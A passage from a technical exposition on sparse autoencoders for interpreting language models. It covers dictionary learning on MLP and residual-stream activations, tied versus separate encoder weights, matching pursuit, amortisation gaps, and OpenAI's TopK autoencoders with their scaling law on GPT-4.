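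The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons. A zero meant that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis. The team regarded latents and neurons that scored above 8 as quite interpretable.

The gap is very large, but the sample is small. A single rater scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The sample also excluded the dead and ultra-rare latents, which make up about 11% of the dictionary. The authors add that most activations are weak, and the latents were least clear in the weak intervals. Some latents fitted their interpretation over the top 60% of their range but became steadily harder to interpret below that. Because the latents were sampled at random, the results are also limited evidence about the ones that matter most to the model, although the authors' impression was that those are clearer than average.

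They then used Anthropic's language model Claude to evaluate more latents. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. Claude also predicted, from the explanation alone, whether the latent makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. These automated scores can mislead, since latents from a transformer with shuffled weights had a higher median score for predicted activations than latents from the trained one.

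### How much of the MLP the dictionary captures

When its reconstruction replaced the real MLP activations, the main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues expected further gains to become steadily harder, because recovering the remaining loss would depend on more and rarer features. They also warned that 79% is not the share of the MLP that a person can now understand, since not every latent is interpretable and some may have unrelated meanings when weakly active.

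A lower $\lambda$ raises the figure at the price of more active latents. Anthropic's April 2024 update shows the trade for a one-layer model, with the revised training method and 131,072 latents:

| $\lambda$ | Average L0 | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.13 | 91% |
| 5 | 39 | 0.07 | 96% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.03 | 98% |

These values of $\lambda$ are not comparable with the value of 0.004 used in 2023, because the team had changed both the loss and the scale of the data.

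Bricken and colleagues suspected that the zero baseline makes the 2023 percentages look better than they should. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a transformer with a small MLP from scratch.

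## Pythia models: what the encoder does that the decoder does not

Bricken and colleagues gave their autoencoder one matrix for encoding and another for decoding. Cunningham and colleagues, who published at about the same time, used a single matrix for both. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models, and worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M ($d = 512$) and Pythia-410M ($d = 1{,}024$). Their autoencoder is

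$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top} z = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i \, d_i ,$$

with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i .$$

Row $i$ of $M$ has length 1 and is both the encoder direction and the dictionary direction of latent $i$. Weights shared in this way are called tied. There is no output bias. The coefficient $\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$ did earlier.

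"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" gives three reasons for tying the encoder and decoder weights. The direction that detects a feature should be the same, or nearly the same, as the one that represents it. Tying also halves the memory, and it leaves no doubt about which vector is the latent's direction. It did no harm on residual-stream data but some harm on MLP data. In an MLP dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to interpret, so the active ones did not form an overcomplete dictionary. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more latents active.

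These training runs were small, using 5 to 50 million activation vectors and taking less than an hour on one GPU. The reconstructions lost enough information that replacing the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with them raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40.

### Comparison with other sets of directions

Cunningham and colleagues scored the latents much as Bricken and colleagues did, but used OpenAI's models instead of Claude. GPT-4 wrote each explanation from five text fragments on which the latent was strongly active. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on ten other fragments, five with high activation and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 responds to the letter W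 and words that begin with it. GPT-4's explanation for the latent that scored −0.11 was "actions performed by a subject or object".

They compared 150 latents per layer with 150 directions from each of four other sources:

- single entries of the residual stream
- random directions
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variance as possible
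- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data are far from a bell curve

The latents scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they were only about as good as ICA, and in the last of the six layers they had almost no advantage. Worse dictionaries in the later layers may explain this, but so may the scoring method, which gave GPT-4 only the text on which a latent was active. Late latents are often easier to explain by their effect on the next token.

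A latent with a negative bias is active on fewer inputs than a PCA direction, which could make it easier to explain. To check this, the team let only a fixed number of PCA or ICA directions be active at once, matching the average number of active latents in the autoencoder. Sparsity accounted for only a small part of the autoencoder's advantage. The advantage also didn't depend on overcompleteness, since dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well, though larger dictionaries gave better reconstruction.

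### Patching one behaviour

High scores for explanations do not show that the language model uses the directions. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on a simple task, completing sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The correct continuation is "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a second version of the sentence with another name, such as "Vanessa", in place of "Bob", and recorded the latent activations $\bar{z}$ at layer 11. Then they ran the original sentence and changed the activation vector at each token $t$ to

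$$x_t' = x_t + \sum_{i \in F} (\bar{z}_{t,i} - z_{t,i})\, d_i ,$$

where $F$ is the set of latents to patch. If $F$ contains the latents that carry the name, the model should now predict what it predicts for the second sentence. The team measured the remaining difference by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. An existing search algorithm put the latents in order of usefulness, using 50 examples of the task.

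Reaching any given divergence took fewer patches with the autoencoder than with PCA, and smaller changes to the activation vectors. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty ($\alpha = 0$) had no such advantage. But the dictionaries with the strongest penalty could not bring the divergence as low, because they reconstruct less of the activation vector and a patch can only change what the dictionary represents.

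They also traced connections between layers of Pythia-70M. One latent in the last layer is active inside parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely. They took 20 texts on which this latent reached at least half its maximum activation, removed each latent of the previous layer in turn, and ranked those latents by how much removing them weakened the parenthesis latent. Repeating this layer by layer gave a tree of causes, which included latents for dates and acronyms.

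### Two overlapping directions

Tied weights work well if the dictionary directions are nearly perpendicular, but similar features can have similar directions. Take

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.6, 0.8),$$

which have a dot product of 0.6. If only the second feature is present, $x = d_2$, and a shared matrix gives latent 1 a pre-activation of 0.6. ReLU keeps it because it is positive. A bias of −0.6 would remove this false reading, but not the reading of 1.2 that appears when the second feature has strength 2.

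Now let latent 1 have the encoder direction $e_1 = (1, -0.75)$. Its dot product with $d_1$ is 1, and with $d_2$ it is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. Similarly, $e_2 = (0, 1.25)$ has a dot product of 0 with $d_1$ and 1 with $d_2$. The dictionary directions are unchanged.

| $x$ | $z$ with a shared matrix | Squared error | $z$ with separate matrices | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ | $(1,\ 0.6)$ | 0.36 | $(1,\ 0)$ | 0 |
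| $d_2$ | $(0.6,\ 1)$ | 0.36 | $(0,\ 1)$ | 0 |
| $2d_1 + d_2$ | $(2.6,\ 2.2)$ | 2.66 | $(2,\ 1)$ | 0 |

The decoder direction determines what a latent adds to the reconstruction, so it should match the direction of the feature. The encoder direction has to pick out that feature without responding to others that point in similar directions, so it tilts away from them. If the encoder and decoder share one matrix, training can reduce false responses only by changing the bias or by moving the shared direction away from the feature's true direction, which makes the reconstruction worse.

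The tilt gives $e_1$ a length of 1.25, so noise in $x$ affects latent 1 a quarter more than it would through the unit vector $d_1$. When the data are noisy, the best encoder direction will therefore usually cancel only part of the overlap.

### More directions than dimensions

Suppose the dictionary also contains $d_3 = (0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder direction $(1, -0.75)$ gives a reading of 1.2 on $d_3$, more than the 1 it gives on its own feature, $d_1$. Tilting it away from $d_2$ has tilted it towards $d_3$. No encoder direction that gives 1 on $d_1$ can give 0 on both $d_2$ and $d_3$. Such a direction must have the form $(1, t)$, so its readings on $d_2$ and $d_3$ are $0.6 + 0.8t$ and $0.6 - 0.8t$. These add up to 1.2, so at least one of them is 0.6 or more.

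Perfect cancellation for every pair is impossible when there are more latents than activation dimensions ($m > d$). The product $W_{\text{enc}} W_{\text{dec}}$ is an $m \times m$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is latent $i$'s reading on direction $j$. Perfect cancellation would make this product the identity matrix, which has rank $m$, where rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. But the product maps its input through a vector with $d$ entries, so its rank is at most $d$.

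ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so unwanted readings need only be zero or less. The three directions 120 degrees apart meet this condition, which is why the encoder made no error when one feature was present alone. It fails again with two features, because if feature 2 has a negative reading on latent 1, it lowers latent 1 when both are present. For the encoder to be right in every case, all the unwanted readings must be exactly zero, which is impossible by the rank argument. A bias does not help, because a latent can match its feature at every strength only if its bias is zero.

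O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this for any encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU, even where the sparse code is in principle recoverable from $x$. But this is a worst-case result, which assumes that any two features can occur together and requires an exact answer every time. An encoder close to the true dictionary can still find the right latents for most random combinations, so only experiments can show how large the errors are in practice.

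### The two directions in trained autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues observed the tilt in their one-layer model. Three latents for different kinds of base64 text have similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions are further apart, which helps to distinguish the three kinds of text. In Neel Nanda's replication, published with their study, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the encoder and decoder directions are clearly related but, on this evidence, far from identical. In the example above, $e_1$ and $d_1$ have a similarity of 0.8.

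The residual stream may be different. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, report that the encoder and decoder directions are highly aligned in autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. That would fit Cunningham and colleagues' finding that tying the encoder and decoder weights did harm only on MLP data.

Liu and Deng treat each latent as a pair of directions. The encoder direction reads from the residual stream, and the decoder direction writes to it. They compare the encoder direction with the model's input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) to see which tokens would activate the latent. They multiply the decoder direction by the output weights to see which tokens it makes more likely. A latent passes their test if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a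 few tokens.

In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder pass rate is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network, while the decoder pass rate starts near zero and rises to more than 50% in the last layer. Someone who looked only at decoder directions would conclude that the early latents have no clear link to tokens. In Gemma 2, the two pass rates are about the same, as one would expect from aligned directions in a model that uses the same embeddings for input and output.

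An ablation experiment tested the decoder side. Removing a latent that had passed the test changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. For comparable latents that had failed the test, the median was 0.02 to 0.13. Ablation removes what a latent writes, so this experiment does not test the claims about what latents read.

Two matrices are not the only way to let the directions differ. In the two-direction example, a single matrix turns each dictionary direction into its encoder direction:

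$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G d_1 = e_1, \qquad G d_2 = e_2 .$$

*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) describes an autoencoder built on this principle. The autoencoder applies one learned linear map to the activation vector, uses the same unit directions to detect and to reconstruct, and applies a second map to return to the original space. For Gemma-2-2B, with $d = 2{,}304$ and 16,384 latents, the two maps have about 10.6 million weights, while a separate encoder matrix would have about 37.7 million.

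This autoencoder did better than the available alternatives on SAEBench, a set of standard tests, for both Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. It did only marginally better on a second benchmark, which tests how well simple classifiers work on the latents. Much of what a separate encoder matrix learns may therefore be a correction common to all latents. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoder matrix, because the new design also drops the separate bias for each latent.

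### Sparse coding as a search

Every encoder so far computes the code in one pass. Classical sparse coding instead solves an optimisation problem for each activation vector:

$$\min_{z} \ \lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\, z \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries in } z .$$

If we knew which $k$ latents to use, finding their strengths would be an ordinary least-squares problem. Choosing them is the hard part, because there are about $7 \times 10^{53}$ ways to choose 20 latents out of 4,096.

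Sparse coding probably has no shortcut that avoids searching through the many options, because it contains other hard problems as special cases. Suppose we have $d$ items and a list of groups of three items, and ask whether some of the groups together contain every item exactly once. Make each group a direction with a 1 for each of its three items and 0 elsewhere, and let $x$ consist of $d$ ones. A code with $d/3$ active latents can fill all $d$ entries only if the groups do not overlap, so an exact reconstruction with that few latents exists only when the puzzle has a solution, and always exists when it does. The puzzle is NP-complete, so sparse coding is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

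That is again a statement about the worst case. Replacing the limit on active latents with an L1 penalty gives a problem that standard iterative methods can solve, and under suitable conditions it leads to the right latents. Matching pursuit is a greedy alternative:

1. Start with the residual $r = x$ and a code of zeros.
2. Take the dot product of $r$ with every dictionary direction and pick the latent with the largest.
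3. Add that dot product to the latent's activation.
4. Subtract the dot product times the direction from $r$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the allowed number of steps is used up.

With the three directions 120 degrees apart and $x = 2d_1 + d_2$, the one-pass encoder missed the second feature altogether. Matching pursuit finds it in the second step:

| Step | Dot products with the residual | Choice | Code so far | Squared error |
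|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1.5,\ 0,\ -1.5)$ | $d_1$ | $(1.5,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 0.75 |
| 2 | $(0,\ 0.75,\ -0.75)$ | $d_2$ | $(1.5,\ 0.75,\ 0)$ | 0.19 |
| 3 | $(0.375,\ 0,\ -0.375)$ | $d_1$ | $(1.875,\ 0.75,\ 0)$ | 0.05 |
| 4 | $(0,\ 0.19,\ -0.19)$ | $d_2$ | $(1.875,\ 0.94,\ 0)$ | 0.01 |

The first subtraction removes the interference that had hidden $d_2$. The code then approaches the correct $(2, 1, 0)$. Alternatively, stopping after two steps and refitting the two strengths by least squares gives the exact answer immediately.

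Matching pursuit needs no encoder matrix. It detects features with the dictionary directions themselves, as tied weights do, and handles overlap by subtracting each detected feature's contribution before looking for the next. But 20 steps take about 20 times as much compute as one encoder pass, and the steps must run in sequence.

### How much the linear encoder loses

A sparse autoencoder learns an encoder during training and then uses it to compute the code for every input, instead of searching for the best code each time. Statisticians call this amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best codes that a search could find. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), a paper on vision models, points out that the gap vanishes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

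O'Neill and colleagues first measured the linear encoder's shortfall on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. In one experiment, they trained encoders directly on the correct codes. The correlation with the true activations was about 0.1 higher for an MLP encoder with 1,024 hidden units than for the linear encoder. This training did not use the usual loss, so the difference came from the linear encoder's form. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the difference was slightly larger.

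When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, the MLP encoder recovered the activations only slightly better than the linear encoder did, while sparse coding outperformed both by more than 10%.

They also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small at layer 9, where $d = 768$. GPT-4o explained 500 random latents from each dictionary, and a second GPT-4o instance used the explanations to predict which texts would activate each latent.

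| Method | Normalised error | Average L0 | Median F1 of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear encoder with ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder beat the linear one on all three measures, although 22% of its latents were dead, compared with 11% for the linear encoder. O'Neill and colleagues do not know why it did so well. The linear encoder was the older kind with an L1 penalty. Sparse coding did not repeat its success on the artificial data, and they think they probably trained it poorly. Its L0 is hard to compare with the others because none of its activations were exactly zero, so the figure counts only those above a small threshold. GPT-4o based its explanation of each latent only on the texts that activated it most.

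In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders that use matching pursuit as the encoder. On artificial data with 20 features, some of them subcategories of others, theirs was the only design that recovered the relations both between and within levels, as long as the overlap was moderate. On four vision models, it also explained more variance than the standard designs at the same sparsity. Their results for language models are preliminary, and a companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), used handwritten digits. The evidence for language models in this group of studies therefore comes mostly from one layer of GPT-2 Small.

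### Can a solver be too strong?

Bricken and colleagues worried, for two reasons, that a stronger method might find features the language model cannot access. First, recovering features exactly from superposition is NP-hard, and the network is certainly not doing that. Second, a sparse autoencoder's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at recovering them.

The NP-hardness argument is weak against matching pursuit, which takes only a short series of easy steps. The comparison with an MLP layer is more convincing, because whichever part of a transformer reads the residual stream next starts with a linear map. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a one-step encoder is too restrictive, because representations in a transformer result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation. Later layers could also subtract interference in several steps. This reply is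 weak for the one-layer model, where little more than a linear map follows the MLP.

The GPT-2 result shows that a more powerful encoder can produce latents that are no harder to explain, but this doesn't establish that GPT-2 uses those latents. To test that, one would have to ablate the latents that only the stronger encoder finds and see whether the model's predictions change.

A strong solver can also fit the data with features that are not present. With the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, -0.8)$, the sum $d_2 + d_3$ equals $1.2\,d_1$. If the second and third features are present with equal strength, the sparsest code contains only the first, which reconstructs the input exactly with one latent instead of two. Exact matches like this should be rare in high dimensions, but a search through a large dictionary has many chances to find an approximate one.

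In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a similar effect on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Matching pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the data better by exploiting the noise from overlapping features, without learning the true directions. No language model uses these data, so the experiment supports a concern about overfitting but not the original concern about access. On language models, matching pursuit autoencoders also reconstruct well but score poorly on SAEBench. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues note that choosing latents one after another has improved reconstruction on language models, but not the accuracy of classifiers that use the latents.

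## GPT-4: keeping only the k largest latents

With an L1 penalty, researchers control the number of active latents indirectly, by trying different values of $\lambda$ until the average L0 is close to their target. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the penalty with Makhzani and Frey's 2013 rule, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token and sets the others to zero. They trained their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

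The activation vectors came from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The team expected a layer near the end to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. They fed the model passages of only 64 tokens and rescaled every activation vector to length 1, so that each token counted about equally in the loss. Each batch held 131,072 tokens, 16 times as many as in Bricken and colleagues' study, and the team had to split the weights of the largest autoencoder into 512 parts. Sparsity greatly reduced the computation because the decoder uses only the columns of the $k$ active latents, but the encoder still has to compute all 16 million pre-activations for every token.

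### Selection by rank

The encoder is

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),$$

and the decoder is the usual one. There is no encoder bias. Adding one made no difference to the final error in the team's tests, although training converged slightly faster with it.

In the earlier example, the four pre-activations are $(3.0,\ 0.4,\ 0.3,\ -1.0)$. Only the first latent's feature is present, at strength 3, and the other three numbers are interference.

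| Encoder | $z$ | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | $(3.0,\ 0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0)$ | 3 | 0.25 |
| ReLU, bias $-0.5$ | $(2.5,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | $(3.0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 1 | 0 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | $(3.0,\ 0.4,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 2 | 0.16 |

With $k = 1$, TopK removes both false positives and leaves the correct value unchanged, which no choice of bias could do. With $k = 2$, it also keeps one false positive, which is caused by interference. TopK activates a latent if fewer than $k$ others have higher pre-activations, whereas ReLU considers only the latent's own pre-activation.

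The loss is the squared error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. It needs no sparsity term because the number of active latents is always $k$, and a constant has no gradient. Removing the L1 penalty also removes the shrinkage it causes. For an isolated feature of strength $a$, the loss $(a - z)^2$ is smallest at $z = a$. The decoder columns no longer need a fixed length, since there is no L1 penalty that could be lowered by rescaling them. The team still kept the columns at length 1 because this slightly lowered the error.

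The choice of $k$ affects what the latents represent as well as how many are active. On handwritten digits, Makhzani and Frey got very local fragments of pen strokes with $k = 100$ and longer strokes with $k = 40$. When fewer latents can be active, each has to account for more of the input.

### Gradients and dead latents

Once TopK has chosen its set of latents, the rest of the computation is linear. The gradient with respect to a chosen latent's activation is

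$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = -2\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}),$$

and for every other latent it is zero. In the example with $k = 2$, the reconstruction contains an unwanted $0.4\,d_2$, so the gradient for the second latent is 0.8 and a training step lowers its pre-activation. The third and fourth latents do not change at all. That would be true even if one of them had been the right choice, since the loss depends only on the latents that TopK selected.

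Makhzani and Frey saw keeping only the k largest latents as a version of sparse coding that takes less computation. A classical algorithm chooses the active set, solves for the best strengths by least squares, and repeats. Their autoencoder chooses the set in one pass and replaces the exact solution with a single gradient step.

The drawback is that a latent that never ranks among the top $k$ never learns. This is more likely in a wide dictionary, where more latents compete for the same $k$ places. If $k$ is 32 and there are 16 million latents, the average latent is active on about one token in 500,000. In tests on GPT-2 Small, an open model from 2019, Gao and colleagues found that without preventive measures, up to 90% of the latents in a 2-million-latent autoencoder died, meaning they stopped activating.

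One of their two countermeasures is to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially reads and writes along the same direction. Training can then move the two apart, unlike with Cunningham and colleagues' tied weights. The paper reports that this works without deriving why, but a case with one active latent suggests a reason. If $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero and the latent has activation $z$ and unit decoder direction $d$, the squared error is

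$$\lVert x \rVert^2 - 2z\,(d \cdot x) + z^2 .$$

When a latent's encoder and decoder directions match, $z = d \cdot x$, and the latent lowers the error by $z^2$ from the first training step. If the decoder direction is unrelated to the encoder direction, $d \cdot x$ is close to zero and the latent raises the error by about $z^2$. Training would then lower the latent's pre-activation, and other latents would replace it in the top $k$.

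The other countermeasure is an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that gives dead latents something to learn:

1. Mark a latent as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error of the ordinary reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Keep the 512 largest pre-activations among the dead latents only, and decode them into an estimate $\hat{e}$ of that error.
4. Add $\tfrac{1}{32} \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$ to the loss.

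Dead latents therefore move towards whatever the other latents fail to reconstruct, and can become useful enough to get back into the top $k$. Until then, they add nothing to $\hat{x}$. Bricken and colleagues' resampling had the same aim, but it overwrote weights at a few fixed steps and made the loss jump. AuxK acts at every step and adds only about 10% to the computation, because the encoder has already computed the pre-activations.

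With either measure, the number of dead latents in the GPT-2 tests generally fell during training after an early spike. In the 16-million-latent GPT-4 autoencoder, 7% of the latents, or more than a million, were dead at the end of training.

### TopK against ReLU

At a given L0, TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents reconstructed the activation vectors better than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, and the advantage grew with dictionary size. The TopK autoencoders did about as well as the gated autoencoders of Rajamanoharan and colleagues. When the team put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 Small, TopK did best of the designs they tried, and its lead was larger than expected from the reconstruction errors alone.

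The team tuned the ReLU baselines by trying four learning rates and five penalty strengths, and resampled dead latents four times during training. These baselines ended up with no more dead latents than the TopK autoencoders, so dead latents cannot explain the gap between them.

TopK latents were also easier to describe than ReLU latents. The team used a program that needs little compute to turn a latent's activating texts into short token patterns with wildcards. For TopK, these patterns predicted over 1.5 times as large a share of each latent's activity as for ReLU, with only slightly more false alarms. This fits the idea that TopK removes weak, spurious activations like the 0.4 and 0.3 in the example. Token patterns are still crude explanations. When the team replaced every latent's activation in GPT-2 Small with the value its pattern predicted, the best result was better than predicting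 each token from the previous one alone, but far worse than with the real activations.

To measure shrinkage directly, Gao and colleagues ran a trained encoder, recorded which latents were active, and froze that set and the decoder. They then adjusted only the non-zero activations, keeping them positive, to minimize the squared error. If an autoencoder underestimates its activations, this adjustment should raise them.

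For ReLU autoencoders, the activations rose on average. For TopK autoencoders, they changed less, and some rose while others fell, with no overall tendency. Overlap between directions should cause some change. With $d_1 \cdot d_2 = 0.6$ and a shared encoder and decoder matrix, the input $2d_1 + d_2$ gave the code $(2.6,\ 2.2)$, which this procedure would lower to $(2,\ 1)$. With directions 120 degrees apart, $d_1 + d_2$ gave $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, which it would raise to $(1,\ 1)$.

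The adjustment lowered the error for both kinds of autoencoder but closed only part of the gap between them. Since the adjusted activations are the best possible for the given latents and decoder, the rest of the gap must come from which latents are active or from the decoder's directions, not from shrinkage.

### Changing k after training

Gao and colleagues changed $k$ after training to test whether a single autoencoder could use few latents for a quick description and many for an accurate one. Each additional latent improved the reconstruction up to the value of $k$ used in training. Beyond that value, the error kept falling slightly and then rose substantially. The effect on GPT-2's predictions was milder.

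The four pre-activations show how this can happen. An autoencoder trained with $k = 1$ reconstructs that input perfectly, so training on it doesn't change the 0.4 and 0.3. Setting $k = 3$ later adds both values to the reconstruction and raises the squared error from 0 to 0.25.

The remedy, Multi-TopK, adds up the losses for two values of $k$, for example

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k),$$

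where $\mathcal{L}(k)$ is the squared error with $k$ active latents. For $k = 32$, the autoencoder also has to reconstruct well with 128. This was enough to make the error fall steadily over the whole range, at the price of a slightly higher error at $k$ itself.

*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by averaging the error over every number of active latents from 1 to 128. This takes little extra computation, because adding the latents one by one in order of size produces all 128 reconstructions in a single pass. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, one autoencoder trained this way matched or beat TopK autoencoders trained separately for $k = 32$, 64 and 128.

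They also found that when they trained an ordinary TopK autoencoder with $k = 128$ and then lowered $k$, many latents became almost dead, meaning active on fewer than one token in 100,000. Those latents had only ever ranked low among the 128 largest. With the averaged loss, far more latents stayed in use. In an automated test, latents trained with this loss were about as interpretable with 128 active as with 32, while those of ordinary TopK autoencoders scored worse with 128.

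### The scaling law

Because $k$ fixes L0 exactly, one can vary the size of the dictionary without also changing the sparsity. Gao and colleagues trained many autoencoders on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, and fitted the normalised error with

$$L(m, k) = \exp\big(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_m \ln m + \gamma \ln k \ln m\big) + \exp\big(\zeta + \eta \ln k\big).$$

The fitted constants are $\alpha = -0.50$, $\beta_k = 0.26$, $\beta_m = -0.017$, $\gamma = -0.042$, $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$.

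For $k = 32$, $\ln k$ is 3.47. With $2^{17}$ (131,072) latents, $\ln m$ is 11.78, and the first exponent is

$$-0.50 + 0.90 - 0.20 - 1.72 \approx -1.51,$$

which gives $e^{-1.51} \approx 0.22$. The second exponent is $-1.32 - 0.29 = -1.61$, which gives 0.20. The predicted error is therefore 0.42, meaning that the reconstruction leaves 42% of the variance unexplained. The same calculation for other cases gives:

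| $k$ | Latents | First term | Second term | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $2^{17}$ | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 32 | $2^{24}$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 128 | $2^{17}$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 128 | $2^{24}$ | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

At $k = 32$, the first term is proportional to $m^{-0.16}$, so each doubling of the dictionary lowers it by about 11%. At $k = 128$, the exponent is $-0.22$ and a doubling lowers it by about 14%. Because $\gamma$ is negative, additional latents help more when more of them can be active at once. By this law, increasing $k$ from 32 to 128 with a dictionary of $2^{17}$ latents reduces the error by 0.08, while making that dictionary 128 times larger at $k = 32$ reduces it by 0.12.

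The figures for $2^{24}$ latents (about 16.8 million) are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues fit the law to dictionaries with roughly ten thousand to a few hundred thousand latents, and they did not have the compute to train the 16-million-latent autoencoder until it stopped improving. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to reach that point grew as about $m^{0.65}$, so a dictionary 128 times larger needs about 23 times as many tokens. The law also fails when $k$ approaches $d$. In GPT-2 Small, where $d = 768$, the trends clearly deviated from the law by $k = 512$, and many latents were active on a large share of tokens.

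### The irreducible term

The second term does not depend on the size of the dictionary. Taken literally, it implies that no dictionary could explain more than about 80% of the variance with 32 active latents. But an infinitely wide autoencoder can reconstruct everything, so Gao and colleagues had expected no such term. The fit was much worse without it.

They hypothesized that activation vectors mix components with different amounts of structure, some of which may be close to random noise. To test how autoencoders handle noise, they trained TopK autoencoders on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries. The error fell as $m^{-0.04}$, where $m$ is the number of latents, compared with about $m^{-0.26}$ for real GPT-2 activations of the same dimension. Halving the error would therefore take about 14 times as many latents for the GPT-2 activations and over 30 million times as many for the noise,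 so the error from a noisy component would look constant over any practical range of $m$.

The team does not claim to have settled the question. If they are right, the second term measures what a sparse sum of directions cannot describe efficiently. That may include another kind of structure that the language model uses, so we can't assume all of it is noise.

### Ten per cent of the compute

The 16-million-latent autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with its reconstruction in place of the residual stream, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. An example with invented numbers shows how both figures can be true. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact model and 10.0 when zeros replace the residual stream. Recovering 98.2% of the difference of 8.0 leaves a loss of 2.14. The increase of 0.14 is small relative to 8.0, but language models improve slowly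 with compute. If training with ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.14, using the reconstruction cancels that improvement.

The compute measure gives a better idea of how much is missing because it expresses the damage in terms of something people pay for. It requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which OpenAI had for GPT-4 but most researchers don't have for the models they study. It is also an average over all text, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute may well make different mistakes from GPT-4 with a reconstruction.

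OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimated that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of latents. Many of the autoencoder's 16 million latents had no clear meaning. One clear example responds to phrases about people and things being flawed, but OpenAI reported that others were active in no recognisable pattern, or on text unrelated to their usual subject.

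Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze the autoencoder and trained small changes to the language model's weights, so that its predictions with the reconstruction came closer to those of the original model. On Gemma 2 models, this closed 30 to 55% of the gap in loss. The benefit was greatest with several autoencoders at once, because their errors compound. With seven TopK autoencoders in Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptation reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. The adapted model is not quite the model one wanted to explain, so a finding about it needs checking in the original.

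### Exactly k latents for every token

The main objection to TopK is that it gives every token the same number of latents, regardless of how much there is to represent. Gao and colleagues listed this first among their limitations and said it would be better to fix the average L0.

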